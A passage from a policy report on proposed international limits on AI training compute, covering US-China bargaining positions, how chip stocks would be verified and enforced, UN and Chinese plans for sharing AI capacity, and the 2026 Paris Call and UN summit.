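| 16 H100e | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text is stricter than this timetable, since it gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The longer timetable looks more realistic.

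Better algorithms would weaken the limits. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that rate, 16 H100s could do in 27 days what takes them two years now. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and this is its most controversial feature. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the restriction but see no alternative, because progress could continue through software if only chips were limited.

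Two of the draft's assumptions have become less sound since 2025. It suggests connecting chips with slow cables, which would still let them generate answers for users but not train large models. This is less effective now that so much of training consists of generating text. Scher and colleagues also thought that running existing models would contribute little to building better ones. Developers in both countries now say their models speed up research, so an effective agreement would probably also have to monitor how models are run, which is harder than monitoring training.

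### Bargaining from unequal positions

The United States has roughly 30 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power within its borders and China has about 3 million, so the effect of an agreement depends heavily on what it limits. Freezing both countries' stocks would make the tenfold American lead permanent, while capping each country at 3 million would require the US to switch off nine-tenths of its AI computing power.

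An equal limit on training runs favours China, because it makes most of the American chips useless for training. SpaceX's Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 minutes and Huawei's Horinger site in under nine hours, so neither country would be short of chips for permitted runs. The US could still serve far more users. It would also recover faster if the agreement broke down, because Colossus 2 can finish in days a large training run that would take Horinger weeks.

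Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They argue that the lead does little for safety, because a Chinese company would catch up about six months after the US stopped on its own. That estimate fits the lags of four to eight months that most broad tests found in 2026. Their argument assumes that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it. Someone who mainly fears that China will build it first would still want to keep a six-month lead.

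Some of the draft's less prominent terms would benefit the US. Countries that joined could normally buy AI chips from one another, so the US would have to give up most of its controls on chip sales to China. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the US and China, and the draft would restrict research into better chips and manufacturing processes. SMIC's factories would therefore stay well behind TSMC's, and China would still depend on foreign chips, though it could buy more of them.

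Now may be the best time for China to accept a freeze, because its share of the world's computing power has been falling and each year of delay would lock in a smaller share. If Chinese leaders expect domestic production to grow rapidly around 2030, however, they have good reason to wait. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows the risk of unequal limits. It allowed Japan three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as the US or Britain. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

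### Chinese-made and smuggled chips

Production records are easiest to check where a few companies dominate, as TSMC does in logic dies. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN. But Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the US, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

China's domestic supply chain is harder to monitor. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ fourfold and are far too imprecise to verify compliance with a treaty, so inspectors would need access to SMIC, the memory makers and the packaging plants. Low yields would also make working chips easier to hide. About 49 of the 140 Ascend 950 dies on a wafer probably work, so a factory that reported 42 could hide one working die in seven among the rejects. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the factory destroy its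 rejects, much as the draft requires for broken chips.

There is no reliable record of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by more than the total computing power of Colossus 2, so even an honest Chinese declaration could look false to American inspectors. Chinese owners might also hide chips to protect their suppliers from prosecution in the US. An amnesty for anyone who registered their chips would help, but the US government would have to forgive violations it is now trying hard to punish.

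Rented chips cause less trouble if each country registers the chips on its own territory. Malaysia would declare the chips in Johor, and inspectors there could check what a Chinese customer was running on them.

### Trust, secrecy and enforcement

The most obvious objection is that the US and China don't trust each other enough. Supporters reply that verification is meant for countries that don't trust each other. The US and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases during and after the Cold War. Scher and colleagues would also let both countries continue their own spying alongside the joint inspections. But missiles are easier to count than chips, and a country would need to hide only a small part of its chips to break a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspections protect much better against secret projects as large as today's leading training runs.

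AI companies and armed forces also have secrets to protect. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to receive only a simple result, such as pass or fail, from tests on secure hardware. Scher and colleagues' draft, however, would require the developer of any run above 10²² FLOP to give inspectors supervised access to all its code and data. American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models are unlikely to want Chinese officials to have that access. The draft allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, which makes it more acceptable to governments but also makes it easier for them to hide a banned project there.

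Enforcement is the weakest part of these proposals. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and military strikes as possible responses to a serious violation, and hope the threat of these will be enough to deter one. Sanctions take months to have an effect, while the largest data centre can complete a major training run in days. Destroying all AI chips would give other countries years of warning of a violation, but Scher and colleagues rejected this because it would also end the chips' useful applications.

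The draft's voting rules are also a problem because they would apparently let the US or China block an inspection of itself. The two countries would initially be the only members of the executive council, which must approve inspections of suspected secret sites by consensus. Shavit suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, but the other country would still have to decide how to respond.

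Critics also worry that tracking chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would concentrate power far more. Baker and colleagues would limit the danger by exempting small clusters and consumer devices and requiring several countries to approve any remote shutdown.

### Chinese and UN plans for sharing

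Countries with almost no AI chips have little to gain from a cap alone. They mainly want access, and both China and the UN have offered to help.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. It calls for more data centres and networks, cooperation on open-source AI, help for developing countries and platforms for sharing data. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy still described the organisation as a proposal, which they see as part of a Chinese effort to shape the global AI order. China is short of chips itself, so for now it can share open-weight models, training courses and experience of building data centres more easily than computing power.

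In September 2025, the UN launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and invited applications for a scientific panel of 40 experts to advise it. Neither body can inspect a data centre or set a limit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed ways to pay for "computing credits" and shared regional centres, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network now has 27 training and research centres in five regions, and that Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity.

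Even a modest fund could let members train models for local languages or public services, though not compete with the leading developers. A billion dollars would buy 25,000 of Nvidia's B300s at $40,000 each, equivalent to about 63,000 H100s, not counting buildings and electricity. That is only a twentieth of Colossus 2's computing power, but at 40% utilisation it could repeat R1's training run in about two days.

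Such a run would break the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, so the two kinds of proposal can conflict. They are easier to combine if countries share access to chips in monitored data centres instead of distributing the chips. Scher and colleagues offer access to AI infrastructure as a reward for joining. Baker and colleagues point out that verification could also protect the recipients, by confirming that a foreign company was running the model it had promised to share.

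Plans for sharing data are vaguer. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global framework with common rules on where training data comes from, standard contracts, and trusts that would manage data for its owners. Privacy and security laws would keep much of the most valuable data out of any such scheme. The largest shared collections of training text still come from nonprofits and companies, such as Common Crawl and Hugging Face.

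### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose sharing among a narrower group, a loose network of the US and other democracies that would build data centres in one another's territory, secure supplies of minerals and agree on how to report AI accidents. They want democracies to stay ahead, but don't want AI to develop faster overall. They argue that a clear lead would reduce the pressure to neglect safety.

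One paper uses a financial model to compare a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. The countries differ most in the time from approval to operation, which averages 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the US, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million over its lifetime, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The paper therefore advises governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidising power.

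The coalition would help allies that have fallen far behind. All the major publicly known AI data centres in Europe together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. The coalition would do less for poorer countries, and its members would still depend on American chips and companies. China could also see it as another attempt to contain it and become less willing to accept inspections. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think democracies can't safely rely on China's restraint, while Scher and colleagues think nobody can safely win the race. Their disagreement depends on how dangerous advanced AI is and who can be trusted with it, so evidence about chips can't settle it.

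### The Paris Call and the UN summit in Barbados

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. The resulting Paris Call asks governments and developers to build a common system for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive results and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise to let qualified outsiders test their models and to include ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm.

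The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part, but their countries were not among the six. The Next Web reported that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. Two weeks later, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

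Nothing in the French government's announcement would force a signatory to keep these promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that it includes no timetable or sanctions. Independent testing and whistleblower protection would be useful parts of a verification system, but the Call does not require anyone to declare chips, so it would not reveal a hidden data centre.

Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, calling on UN members to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight. The call is not binding. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so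 the work will fall to his successor.

Support for limits has grown within the industry. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted it to continue at speed, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. President Trump called technology leaders together that month, and they adopted a voluntary code of conduct. An international framework without the US and China would cover less than a fifth of the AI computing power that Epoch AI can locate.
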